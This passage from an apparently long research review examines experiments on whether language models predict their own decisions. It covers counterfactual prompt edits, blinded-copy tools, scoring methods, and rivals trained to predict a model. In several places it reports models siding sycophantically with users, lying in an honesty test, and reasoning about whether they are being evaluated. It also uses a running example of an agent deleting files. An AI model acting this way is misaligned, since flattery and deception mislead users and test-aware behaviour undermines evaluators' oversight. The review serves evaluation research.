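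For the last row of the table, the user asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race or gender, and Christian and Mazor filled in a correct rewrite as though the model had written it. The user then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to answer the redacted version. Race and gender no longer had a detectable systematic effect, but the answers were further from the blinded ones than with no instruction at all. GPT-4.1 had become too favourable overall and Qwen too unfavourable.

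The original scenario was still in the model's context, so it could still affect the next word even when the model was told to disregard it. The experimenter therefore has to create the uninformed condition with a fresh context that never contained the fact. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, and they answered in one word without reasoning first, so newer ones may come closer.

### Siding with the user

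The same researchers ran a similar test of sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is asking. They wrote 60 disputes, such as one between flatmates about when to wash the dishes, with each party's account of the same facts. Every prompt contained both accounts in full, and only the order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, which gave 240 prompts. This edit is very clean because all versions of a dispute contain the same arguments.

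Moving the user's label from one party to the other shifted Qwen's preference by an average of 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. Qwen favored the user in all 60 disputes, while GPT-4.1 favored the other party in a minority of them. Instructions did little to reduce Qwen's shift, which stayed above 11 logits with every instruction. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore who the user was, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced its shift but didn't eliminate it. Telling it not to be sycophantic reversed the shift, to 5.94 logits against the user.

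### Asking a blinded copy

A language model, unlike a person, can consult a copy of itself that lacks a particular piece of information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. In the race and gender scenarios, Qwen called the copy 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24% when told to ignore race and gender. When asked what they would have decided without knowing this information, they called it 8% and 35% of the time, respectively. They almost never called it when simply told not to discriminate.

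The queries were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but it left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of its calls, depending on the instruction, and Qwen left them in 65% to 78%. Sometimes a model omitted the question, as if the copy had access to the earlier conversation. So Christian and Mazor also supplied a properly redacted query along with the copy's answer. Both models then mostly adopted that answer. Their decisions came closer to the blinded ones than under any instruction alone, and no group had a significant advantage.

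In the disputes, Qwen hardly ever called the copy. GPT-4.1 called it in roughly 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the instruction, but often gave it too little information. When the researchers supplied the copy's verdict, Qwen accepted it 94% of the time if it favoured the user and 89% of the time if it didn't. For GPT-4.1 the figures were 83% and 76%. Christian and Mazor take the lower acceptance of unfavourable verdicts as evidence that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had received an unbiased verdict and overruled it in the user's favour.

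That may be right for some cases, but the models also overruled verdicts that favoured the user, 6% of the time for Qwen and 17% for GPT-4.1. Most of GPT-4.1's overruling would apparently have happened whichever side the copy took. Only the excess, 5 percentage points for Qwen and 7 for GPT-4.1, suggests sycophancy, and it doesn't show that the model recognised what it was doing.

An experimenter testing self-prediction has to keep the tool that lets a model query its copy switched off. A model that uses it is looking up its measured behaviour, so its accuracy doesn't show whether it could have predicted the answer.

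### Edits that change too much

Christian and Mazor built their prompts from templates because the prompts in the dataset they started from, published by Tamkin and colleagues in 2023, differed in many unintended ways. A language model had written the dataset's 9,450 prompts, varying race, gender and age. Christian and Mazor sorted them into 1,890 groups that should have differed only by race. When they removed the race words, the texts in 91% of the groups were still not identical. In one scenario about a military recruiter, the version for a young white woman said that she had great potential, while the version for a young Black woman said that she had great potential "while young". Different versions described recruits aged 60 as "young", "older" or "elderly". A model that answered two such prompts differently might have been responding to these differences in wording rather than to race.

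With a template, the experimenter writes the scenario once and a program fills in the race, the gender and the matching pronouns. Someone can then check 65 texts by eye instead of thousands. A blinded prompt that calls one person "they" does more than omit information, since some readers would take the pronoun to mean the person is non-binary.

Careful wording doesn't help if the model responds to almost any rewording. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, reframing a report flipped between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, but the models mentioned the new framing in only 20% to 68% of their explanations. Conversely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always mentioned that a probability had gone up, but changed its decision in only 30% of those cases. So the experimenter can't tell which edits mattered by reading the explanations.

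The experimenter can better measure the effect of rewording directly, by rewriting the original log in several ways that keep the facts the same and checking how much the deletion rate changes. If rewording alone changes the rate by 20 points, a 25-point drop with the failure line is weak evidence that the agent responded to the failure. The 90-point drop in the example would be much stronger evidence.

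### Role-play and changed beliefs

An edit may also make a model treat the situation as fiction. Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see prompts from MASK, the honesty test with the secret service agent, in real use. The larger and newer models mostly said no, and rated these prompts much less likely to come up than prompts from real users. Gemini 2.5 Pro often named an AI safety researcher when asked who would probably write such a prompt. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not consider whether a prompt is realistic until someone asks, so these answers don't prove that the model was only acting when it lied to the President.

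In another of their cases, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that a correct answer will let him make a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Gemma 3 27B frequently gave a wrong letter, which would seem like lying if it knew the answer, but then announced that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model trying to deceive him probably wouldn't say so. Smith and colleagues think the model had probably found a compromise between refusing and obeying the demand for one letter. Adding the threat changed the answer, as intended, but didn't produce a clear case of deception.

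The opposite problem arises when the experimenter wants the belief to stay fixed. Smith and colleagues checked whether Gemini was just play-acting when a prompt stated that it was Qwen. They changed the prompt to tell Gemini to pretend to be Qwen, and Gemini returned to its own identity once the user said it could stop role-playing. It usually hadn't done so after the flat statement that it was Qwen. The flat statement also worked only with plausible identities, not with obviously fictional characters.

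They conclude that mere obedience to the system prompt doesn't explain why Gemini held on to the name Qwen. The comparison is good evidence for this but not decisive. Even a merely obedient model might respond differently to an instruction to pretend than to a flat statement of identity, because only the instruction implies that the pretence can end.

The same comparison for the backup agent uses a prompt that asks it to pretend the backup failed. Both this agent and one that read about the failure in the log are then invited to stop pretending. If the first goes back to deleting but the second doesn't, the log more likely changed that agent's view of the backup.

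### Suspicion of a test

Capable models often consider whether a scenario is real. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs in one pre-deployment test. Anthropic found that such awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The two figures come from different tests, and a model can also consider the possibility without changing its behaviour. Cheema complains that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how far the awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction.

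An experimenter can estimate how much suspicion of being tested affects a model's answers by announcing the test. *Value Leakage* (2026) does this with a task called Donation Bet, in which models' own values bias their answers. When a note at the top of each prompt said that it was part of a model evaluation, the models mentioned being tested more often and the bias shrank greatly. The paper infers that hidden suspicion probably wasn't causing the original bias, since the models would then have learned nothing new from the note. This is reasonable, though a model that half suspects a test may still behave differently once someone confirms it.

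If the model is equally suspicious under the original and edited prompts, its suspicion alone would not produce a flip, but any flip would describe how the model behaves when it thinks someone is watching. An edit that raises suspicion, as a conveniently placed warning about a failed backup might, is the more serious problem. The model's written reasoning is an uncertain guide to its suspicion. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models from several companies, like Mythos 5, gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people they were attacking were simulated.

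A more direct check is to run both logs with and without a note announcing an evaluation. If adding the note to the original log stops the agent from deleting, suspicion of being tested is enough to produce the same behaviour as the failure line, and the original change in behaviour is hard to interpret. If the agent still deletes under the original log with the note, but holds back after reading about the failure, suspicion is a much less likely explanation.

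## Asking for the prediction and scoring it

After the runs establish what a model does with each prompt, the experimenter asks the model what it would do. How the question is worded and how the answers are scored both affect how much self-knowledge the model appears to have.

*Two Failures of Self-Consistency in the Multi-Step Reasoning of LLMs* (Chen, Phang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of whether a model can predict what its output would be in another context. The paper calls a model that can do this hypothetically consistent. The model first continued a passage from a Wikipedia article or the first turn of an everyday conversation. It then saw the same prompt with five possible continuations and had to pick the one it would have written. One option was its own continuation, another was the source's actual continuation, and three came from other models.

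Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and the three smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better. The largest, davinci-003, picked its own continuation for 26% to 31% of the Wikipedia passages and 30% to 37% of the conversations. GPT-4 reached 59.9% on the conversations when the continuations were six words long. But the other options in that test came from three much weaker models and a human, so GPT-4 may have done well just by choosing the most polished machine-written option.

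### Forms of the question

Multiple choice is only one way to ask for a prediction. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked 18 models nine types of question, using problems in arithmetic, programming, safety and social bias. They chose a baseline predictor for each type.

| What the model has to say | Form of the answer | Baseline predictor |
|---|---|---|
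| Whether an edit will change its answer | Yes or no | Always the more common answer |
| How likely an edit is to change its answer | Probability | Always the average rate |
| Which of three edits is most likely to change its answer | A, B or C | Always the most common letter |
| Which part of the prompt, if removed, would change its answer most | A, B or C | Always the most common letter |
| How often its output will have some feature | Probability | Always the average rate |
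| How likely it is to answer correctly | Probability | Always the average rate |
| What confidence it stated when it answered earlier | Probability | Always the average confidence |
| What its whole output will be | Free text | A score of zero |
| An edit that would change its answer | Free text | A score of zero |

The yes-or-no question is closest to the test of belief, but it misses any effect that leaves the usual answer unchanged, such as a drop in the backup agent's deletions from 27 of 30 runs to 16.

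Asking for the probability of a change has a different drawback. Zeng and colleagues measure that probability by pairing every original run with every edited run and counting the pairs that disagree. A model that says yes in half its runs under both prompts would get a flip rate of 50%, even though the edit has no effect. For a test of belief, it is better to ask the model how often it would make each choice under each prompt, as in the backup example, and then compare the two rates.

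A question's exact wording seems to matter less than its type. When Zeng and colleagues reworded five of the nine question types for six leading models, the average score changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What the model can see when it predicts

The prediction and the runs need separate contexts. If a model predicts that it will keep the files and then faces the decision in the same conversation, it can make the prediction come true by sticking to it. A model that has just deleted the files may defend that choice when asked what would have changed its mind. However, a fresh context leaves out the reasoning in the original conversation that led to the choice.

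A compromise is to ask for the prediction in a fresh context but tell the model how it answered the original prompt. Zeng and colleagues did this for a random share of their yes-or-no questions, and the six models' average accuracy was 75.6%. It was 76.4% when they did it for every question. Perhaps the models could already work out their original answers, and had trouble only with predicting their answers to the edited prompt.

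The experimenter also decides whether the model may reason before it predicts. If the question contains the whole edited prompt, a model that reasons can solve the edited problem and report whether its answer differs from the original one. This explicit self-simulation is a legitimate way to predict, but it makes the prediction little more than another run. In the study by Zeng and colleagues, switching reasoning on raised the overall score of some model families and lowered that of others.

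### Predicting without working the answer out

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) forbade reasoning altogether in *Me, Myself, and π*. They write π for a model's policy, which gives the probability of each possible next word after a text s. They call a model "f-introspective" for a property f of its output if it can compute f(π, s) directly and accurately. For example, if f is the second word of the answer, the model has to name that word without writing the answer first.

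In one task, models predicted a given word of their own answer, from the first to the tenth. Accuracy ranged from 38.2% for Hermes 4 405B to 60.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. The later words are a better test because a model can get the first word right just by starting to answer. In another task, a model saw an answer it had written and five versions of a question, and had to say which version had produced the answer. Most models were right between 36% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

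Naphade and colleagues' test with ethical dilemmas is closer to predicting a decision. In ten separate runs, a model reasoned and then chose between two actions, which gave the measured rates p. In other contexts, it predicted without reasoning what it would eventually choose, which gave p′. They also had it decide each dilemma on the spot, and these gut answers gave p\*. The gut answers are an important comparison because a model that reports its immediate preference will look self-aware whenever further thought wouldn't have changed its choice.

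They measured how far each forecast was from the considered choices by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a choice between A and B is

KL(p‖q) = p(A) ln[p(A)/q(A)] + p(B) ln[p(B)/q(B)].

A perfect forecast has a divergence of 0, and worse forecasts have higher values. Suppose a model chooses A in 90% of runs after reasoning. A forecast of 70% for A has a divergence of 0.12. If the model chooses A in only 5% of runs when it answers without reasoning, using that 5% as the forecast gives a divergence of 2.38.

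On average, GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its considered choices than its gut answers were. Naphade and colleagues conclude that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without simulating it. But GPT-5.2 could have improved on its gut answers just by hedging, because the measure penalises confident mistakes so heavily. In the example above, a forecast of 50% for A would have a divergence of only 0.37, even though it contains no information. Comparing the predictions with a flat 50% forecast, or with gut answers moved part of the way towards 50%, would help to rule out hedging.

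Their own account of the mechanism also allows another explanation. In Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread the model's attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma, which they think produces "a more careful and broad analysis". If so, asking may have improved the quick decision without making the model use any knowledge of itself.

Naphade and colleagues also tested cross-prediction and found that models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). They averaged over the other models, so a single strong predictor among them might still have matched a model's accuracy in predicting itself.

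### Scoring against a baseline

If a model's answers flip in 5% of cases, the rule "never flips" is right 95% of the time. A model that predicted its flips with 93% accuracy would therefore do worse than a rule that ignores the edits. Zeng and colleagues subtract the baseline predictor's score from the model's score and call the difference skill. A skill of zero means the model did no better than someone who knew only its overall rates.

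Predictions with negative skill can still be useful. Suppose that 5 edits in 100 cause a flip, and the model predicts a flip for 3 of those 5 and for 5 of the other 95. It is right 93 times, so its skill is −0.02. But it predicted a flip for 60% of the edits that caused one and for only 5% of those that didn't, which would be very useful to someone looking for the facts a decision depends on. An experimenter should report those two percentages as well, or test equal numbers of flips and non-flips, which lowers the baseline to 50%.

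For probabilities, the score is 1 − (r − g)², where r is the model's forecast and g is the measured rate. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a program that finds how deeply brackets are nested. It forecast a 0.92 probability of using at least one function from a list of built-ins, because it expected to use the one that returns a maximum. Only one of its five programs used any of them, a rate of 0.20, so the forecast scores 1 − 0.72², or about 0.48. Five runs give a very rough rate, but a true rate of 0.92 would rarely produce only one use in five runs.

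This rule is lenient. A model that always answers 0.5 never scores below 0.75. In the backup example, the worst of the three forecasts, the one for the failure log, still scores 0.89.

| Log | Measured rate | Forecast | Score of the forecast | Score of the average rate (64%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome not recorded | 90% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Backup ran | 97% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Backup failed | 7% | 40% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
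| Mean | | | 0.96 | 0.83 |

The agent's skill is 0.13. The baseline already scores 0.83 out of 1, so perfect forecasts would have a skill of 0.17. The agent achieved 78% of that possible gain. Skill figures from different tasks are hard to compare without this adjustment, which Zeng and colleagues don't make.

### How well models predict their own flips

DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the 18 models, had an overall skill of 0.147. Zeng and colleagues describe this as far from the ceiling of 1, although the true ceiling is lower for the reason just given. General ability was a poor predictor of the results. On the yes-or-no question about flips, some small and mid-sized models improved on their baselines by more than several leading models did.

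One failure involves a school arithmetic problem. Grace weighs 125 pounds, Alex weighs 2 pounds less than four times as much, and the problem asks for their combined weight. The models correctly answered 623 pounds. The edited prompt adds a note that Alex's recorded weight in the dataset is 497 pounds, one pound less than the problem implies. With the note, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in 9 of 10 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all 10. In a separate context, both models predicted that the note would not change their answer, because they would rely on the relationship stated in the problem.

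Claude Opus 4.7 made the same prediction for the same reason. It was right, because the note changed its answer in only 3 of 10 runs. Opus's success is weak evidence that it knew something about itself, since all three models made the same prediction and only their behaviour differed. If each model had put the probability of a change at zero, Opus would have scored 0.91, GPT-5.5 0.19 and Gemini 0.

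Opus made similar mistakes elsewhere. Asked for a program that finds the largest item in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five runs. It did so in all five when the prompt also asked for variables named for\_, while\_ and range\_, which resemble words used to write loops. Opus had predicted no change, because nothing in the request requires a loop. Another prompt asked how many hours a jigsaw puzzle would take and told Opus to give a smaller number than its calculation suggested. Opus predicted that removing this instruction would change its answer most, but it had ignored the instruction every time. Its answer changed in all five runs when the experimenters removed the request to convert to hours.

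In these cases the model seems to have worked out what the text called for and assumed it would do that. A sensible outsider would probably have made the same mistakes.

Some of the apparent errors may be noise in the measured behaviour. For one safety question, the edit counted as most likely to cause a refusal had produced one refusal in five runs and the other two had produced none, a difference that could easily be chance. To rank the 18 models, Zeng and colleagues ran each prompt only once. The Anthropic and OpenAI models that reason before answering sampled their answers at random, so a single run could show a flip that the edit didn't cause. More runs per prompt made little difference to Llama-3.1-8B's overall score, but Zeng and colleagues report this check only for that model.

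### What training improved

Zeng and colleagues also tried to train the skill with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded answers more likely. A helper model proposed edits to prompts from about 100 datasets that the test didn't use. The right answers came from running the model being trained. Each reply earned up to one point for accuracy and half a point for following the required format.

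Training on a mixture of question types raised the overall skill of all three models tested, but the individual results are less encouraging. The table separates two of the nine question types, predicting the whole output and writing an edit that causes a flip, because their baseline is zero and any success on them counts as skill.

| Average skill | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
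| All nine types, before training | −0.007 | 0.108 | 0.080 |
| All nine types, after training | 0.092 | 0.120 | 0.127 |
| The seven types with a real baseline, before | −0.104 | −0.013 | −0.027 |
| The seven types with a real baseline, after | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| Yes-or-no flip question, before | −0.107 | −0.068 | 0.082 |
| Yes-or-no flip question, after | −0.003 | −0.089 | −0.027 |

Before training, all three models did worse than their baselines on the seven types combined. After training, they almost exactly matched the baselines, which is about what they would score if they had learned little beyond their own overall rates. The trained models made a real gain, not visible in the average, on choosing which of three edits would most likely change the answer, where they scored between 0.07 and 0.11. But on the yes-or-no flip question, which matters most for a test of belief, none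 of the three did better than always giving the more common answer would.

Part of the improvement also came from better formatting. A reply that the scoring program couldn't read got the worst possible score, and the untrained GPT-OSS-20B often reached its length limit before answering. Zeng and colleagues estimate that better predictions account for 88% of the rise in Qwen's raw score, but only 45% of Llama's and 38% of GPT-OSS's. The rest came from more replies that the program could read.

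They had trained models to forecast flip rates, and to check for privileged access they then had these models predict one another's. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did. In predicting Qwen, Qwen's skill was 0.129 and GPT-OSS's was 0.067. In predicting GPT-OSS, GPT-OSS's skill was 0.125 and Qwen's was 0.085. However, Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama predicted itself. Llama was a much weaker predictor before training, so this result doesn't rule out privileged access in Llama, but it does show that general ability can outweigh any advantage a model has in predicting itself. Zeng and colleagues conclude that their results are not consistent evidence of introspection.

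### Predicting from an explanation

A model can also predict its behaviour indirectly, by explaining one decision well enough for someone else to predict its other decisions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, its explanation was a bad guide to its behaviour.

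The procedure starts with a question, the model's answer and its explanation. Another model writes related questions, and people judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They found an implied answer for a little over half of the questions. Precision is the share of those implied answers that the model actually gives. Generality measures how varied the questions are, since an explanation that applies to many different cases is more useful than one that only covers near-copies of the original.

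GPT-4 wrote that bacon sandwiches are hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but then wrote that pork belly is not hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 had a precision of about 80%. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise.

A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have guessed right with no explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that comparison. Five predictor models saw a case, the answer that the model under study had given, and a similar case. They predicted its answer to the similar case, once without its explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and A₁ their accuracy with it, then

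normalised simulatability gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

For Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, explanations raised accuracy from 70.4% to 81.2%. This gain of 10.8 points is 36.5% of the possible 29.6. The same adjustment turned the backup agent's skill of 0.13 into 78% of the possible improvement.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. The two medical or personal profiles in a pair differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5% across models. By subject, the gain was largest for diabetes, at 42.8%, and only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It kept straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When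 the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

Explanations might improve predictions because they contain self-knowledge, or because any sensible explanation would. To separate these possibilities, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanations with ones from models in other families that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations were better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, but the substitutes provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Using a model's own explanations adds at most about one correct prediction per hundred.

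The gain also depends on the predictor. The best predictor, Gemini 3 Flash, gained 4.8 points of accuracy, and the weakest, Qwen3-32B, gained 11.9. Without an explanation, predictors often expected a change when the answer stayed the same. They made this error in 17% to 39% of such cases, and explanations reduced that to between 12% and 20%. So explanations helped partly by showing that an answer was stable. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found the opposite bias. The people and models in their study tended to repeat the original answer, and explanations corrected that too. They also found that the benefit depends on how the experimenter constructs the new cases.

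### Models that propose their own edits

A harder test is to have the model write a change to the input that would flip its decision. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used three simple tasks: deciding whether a person earns over $50,000, whether a house costs over $1.5 million, and whether a patient has heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could run the model on every combination and map exactly where its answer changed.

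After each answer, the researchers asked the model to revise the case so that it would have given the opposite answer. They counted the edit as valid if the model gave that opposite answer when it saw the revised case in a fresh context. They also measured how much further the edit went than the smallest one that would have worked. They calculated distance as the average change across the features, with each change expressed as a fraction of that feature's range. For example, if a house is described by four features and the number of bedrooms runs from 1 to 5, adding one bedroom changes that feature by 0.25 of its range, so the distance is 0.25 ÷ 4, or about 0.06.

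With no further instructions, models nearly always produced valid edits. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but its edits were larger than necessary by an average of 0.16 for income, 0.42 for house prices and 0.50 for heart disease. In 46% of cases where it had to push a house over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. Anyone could predict that this would work, so it is almost no evidence of where o3's decision boundary lies.

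When the researchers asked for the smallest edit that would change the model's answer, most edits were too small to change it. Average validity in the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, only 14.9% of edits were the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Random variation and arithmetic explain little of these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of its failed edits failed with every wording. o3 always correctly identified which of four houses was closest to a given one. In 30 samples, DeepSeek-R1 70B's written reasoning compared distances carefully but never addressed whether an edit would change the model's own answer, and often described the decision as if some other model were making it. A six-step plan that told it to predict its own answers raised validity only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

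The low validity makes the models look somewhat more ignorant than they are. A model with a good but imperfect idea of its decision boundary would aim for the nearest point across it and miss about half the time, so 36% is closer to competence than it sounds. Llama's 15% on house prices is harder to explain this way, because it suggests that the model consistently made its edits too small. Mayne and colleagues didn't measure how far the failed edits fell short, so we can't tell near misses from wild guesses.

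Their result also changes how to interpret the highest scores in the study by Zeng and colleagues. All three models in the training experiment did best at writing an edit that flips the answer, with a skill of 0.49 to 0.57 before any training. The instructions asked for a small edit, but the score depended only on whether the answer changed, so a drastic rewrite that changed the answer earned full marks.

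Larger models may be better at this. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models' edits changed the models' own decisions more often than smaller models' edits did, whereas the 2025 experiment found no clear link with general ability. The 2026 study also found a similar trade-off. When a prompt guided models with rationales, their edits were smaller and agreed better with human judgements about which words mattered, but were less likely to change the model's decision.

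### How both results can be right

Harry Mayne is first author on both the pessimistic 2025 paper and the favourable 2026 one. The models in the 2026 paper are newer, but that probably isn't the main reason the results differ, since the small Gemma 3 4B had the highest gain.

The two experiments test different kinds of knowledge. If a model explains that it predicted heart disease partly because of the patient's age, an observer can infer which way a higher age would shift the answer. That improves many predictions about similar patients, even if neither the model nor the observer could tell whether the answer changes at 52 or at 58. Writing the smallest valid edit requires knowing that exact age. The scoring also differs. In the 2026 experiment, explanations count as a success if they correct a third of the predictors' mistakes, and the predictors were still wrong about 18% of the time with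 explanations from the best models. In the 2025 experiment, an edit that falls just short of the boundary counts as a complete failure.

The backup agent could show both patterns. If it explains that it deleted the files because a backup existed, an observer can predict that it will stop after reading that the backup failed. The explanation doesn't help much in predicting what the agent will do if the log shows that the backup completed with three warnings. Coarse predictions are enough for the behavioural criterion, because it compares a clear success with a clear failure. To find out how confident the agent is, the experimenter has to locate the point at which it changes its mind, and should do this by varying the evidence and running the agent instead of asking it.

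## Comparing the model with outside predictors

A system administrator could predict much of what the backup agent would do from general knowledge of AI assistants. Researchers compare a model's self-predictions with those of an outside predictor to test whether the model draws on more than this general knowledge. The comparison is fair only if the outsider is equally well informed, and much of the work since 2024 has sought better outside predictors.

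### Training a rival

Binder and colleagues count a model's correct report of a fact about itself as introspection if a second, stronger model, given the first model's training data and the same question, does not report the fact correctly. Reporting that the second digit of 9 × 4 is 6 doesn't qualify, because many models would get it right. Giving the second model all of the first model's training data is impractical, so they gave it thousands of examples of the first model's behaviour instead.

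One question asked for the second character of the next word a model would give when continuing a list of animals, and another asked whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning. Each model was trained on about 30,000 such questions about itself from six datasets and tested on six others. The outside predictor was trained on the same questions and answers.

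Before training, the models predicted themselves about as accurately as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting itself from 32.6% to 49.4%. The outside predictors were much less accurate than the models were at predicting themselves.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
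| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

A difference in general ability can't explain the advantage, because each model in a pair predicts itself better than the other predicts it. A lack of training data doesn't explain it either. In a separate check, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5, the weakest of the models, had an advantage of less than one percentage point.

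The trained models also learned something about how likely their answers were, although each training example gave only the most likely answer. When Llama predicted the second character of the next animal many times, the frequencies of its predictions were off by 8.7 points on average, compared with 23.0 before training and 21.3 for the rival. Llama had a clear advantage on this measure for first words and second characters, but not for ethical stances or choices among options, which are closer to the decisions that matter in a test of belief.

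### Changing the behaviour to be predicted

A model might do well on these questions because it has memorised a description of itself. To test this, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 ordinary answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training also changed how it answered other prompts, but included no questions about what it would say in a hypothetical case. A model relying on a memorised description should have kept predicting its old behaviour.

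On prompts where the behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The result held after the researchers adjusted the test set because the extra training might have made the model's answers more uniform and so easier to guess. Its accuracy was still low, and when they trained it on more of Claude's answers, it started to lose its ability to predict itself. So at least some of its self-predictions depend on how it currently works, but that dependence is fragile.

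### Predicting an answer by producing it

Binder and colleagues suggest that models predict their own behavior by simulating it. Asked for the second letter of the word it would write after "Near the summits of Mount", a model might internally compute "Fuji" and then answer "u". The rival model fails because it computes a different word.

A sceptic could say that training merely taught the model to ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and work out the second letter of the next word. I think this describes nearly the same process, and the dispute is mostly about whether to call it introspection. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it isn't introspection, at least in the strong sense. They accept that simulation involves privileged access, but they also require the model to represent its own states as its own. They point out that judging the sentiment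 of a text also relies on a model's internal states, and nobody considers that introspection.

Self-simulation would explain where the method failed. Models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of their own response. These depend on long stretches of text that a model can't compute internally before it starts its reply. An agent's decision to delete files may likewise come after pages of logs and reasoning, so success with single words is weak evidence that it could foresee that decision.

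The skill didn't generalize far either. On a benchmark of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, the self-trained GPT-4o scored 0.48 overall, while a control model with similar training scored 0.49. The self-trained model improved on one task, predicting its own tokens, which closely resembles what it had trained on, but it was no better at coordinating with copies of itself.

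### The setting closest to a test of belief

One experiment in the same paper is much more like predicting a flip. A model answers a question, the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model may change its answer. After training, Llama was 74.5% accurate at predicting whether it would change its answer, against a baseline of 50%. GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was 76.5% accurate. Binder and colleagues also found no advantage for self-prediction when the task was to predict whether biasing text, such as a stated opinion, would sway the model.

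Later authors cite this as a negative result for privileged access. The appendix supports that reading, but it gives figures only for Llama and only for "Are you sure?". Karvonen and colleagues also found no advantage after training models to predict the effects of edits, and they call the evidence on hints mixed. In contrast, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models explained their own workings, including the effects of removing part of the input, better than other models could.

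The failure on "Are you sure?" is consistent with self-simulation. To predict that it will change its answer, a model would have to compute its first answer, then its reply to the challenge, and compare the two, all before writing anything. An outside predictor might instead learn a pattern, for instance that Llama changes its answer more often on hard questions. If so, the difference between predicting a word and predicting a change of answer matters a great deal, because the test of belief depends on predicting the change.

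### Controlling for similarity

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, argue that a model could be the best predictor of its own behaviour simply because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. They therefore asked whether a model predicts itself better than a nearly identical model would.

The study covered 21 open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them no extra training. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. Others included base and instruction-trained versions of the same model, models from the same family, and unrelated models.

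The grammar experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, the researchers computed which sentence the model gave a higher probability, and by how much. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and measured how strongly it favoured each reply. If a model has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities more closely than those of a very similar model.

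A model's replies correlated only weakly with its own probabilities, never above 0.25, and about as strongly with those of its near-twins and family members. The correlation was significantly lower only for unrelated models, by 0.03. When the researchers adjusted for how similar two models' probabilities were, unrelated models scored 0.05 higher than the model itself. A model's replies therefore matched its own probabilities less well than its similarity to itself would lead one to expect.

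In a second experiment, the models had to say which of two words better continued a passage. The test used 1,000 items from each of four sources: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random strings of words. The result was the same as in the first experiment, even though items from the last two sources have no right answer for the models to converge on, which should have made any self-knowledge easier to see.

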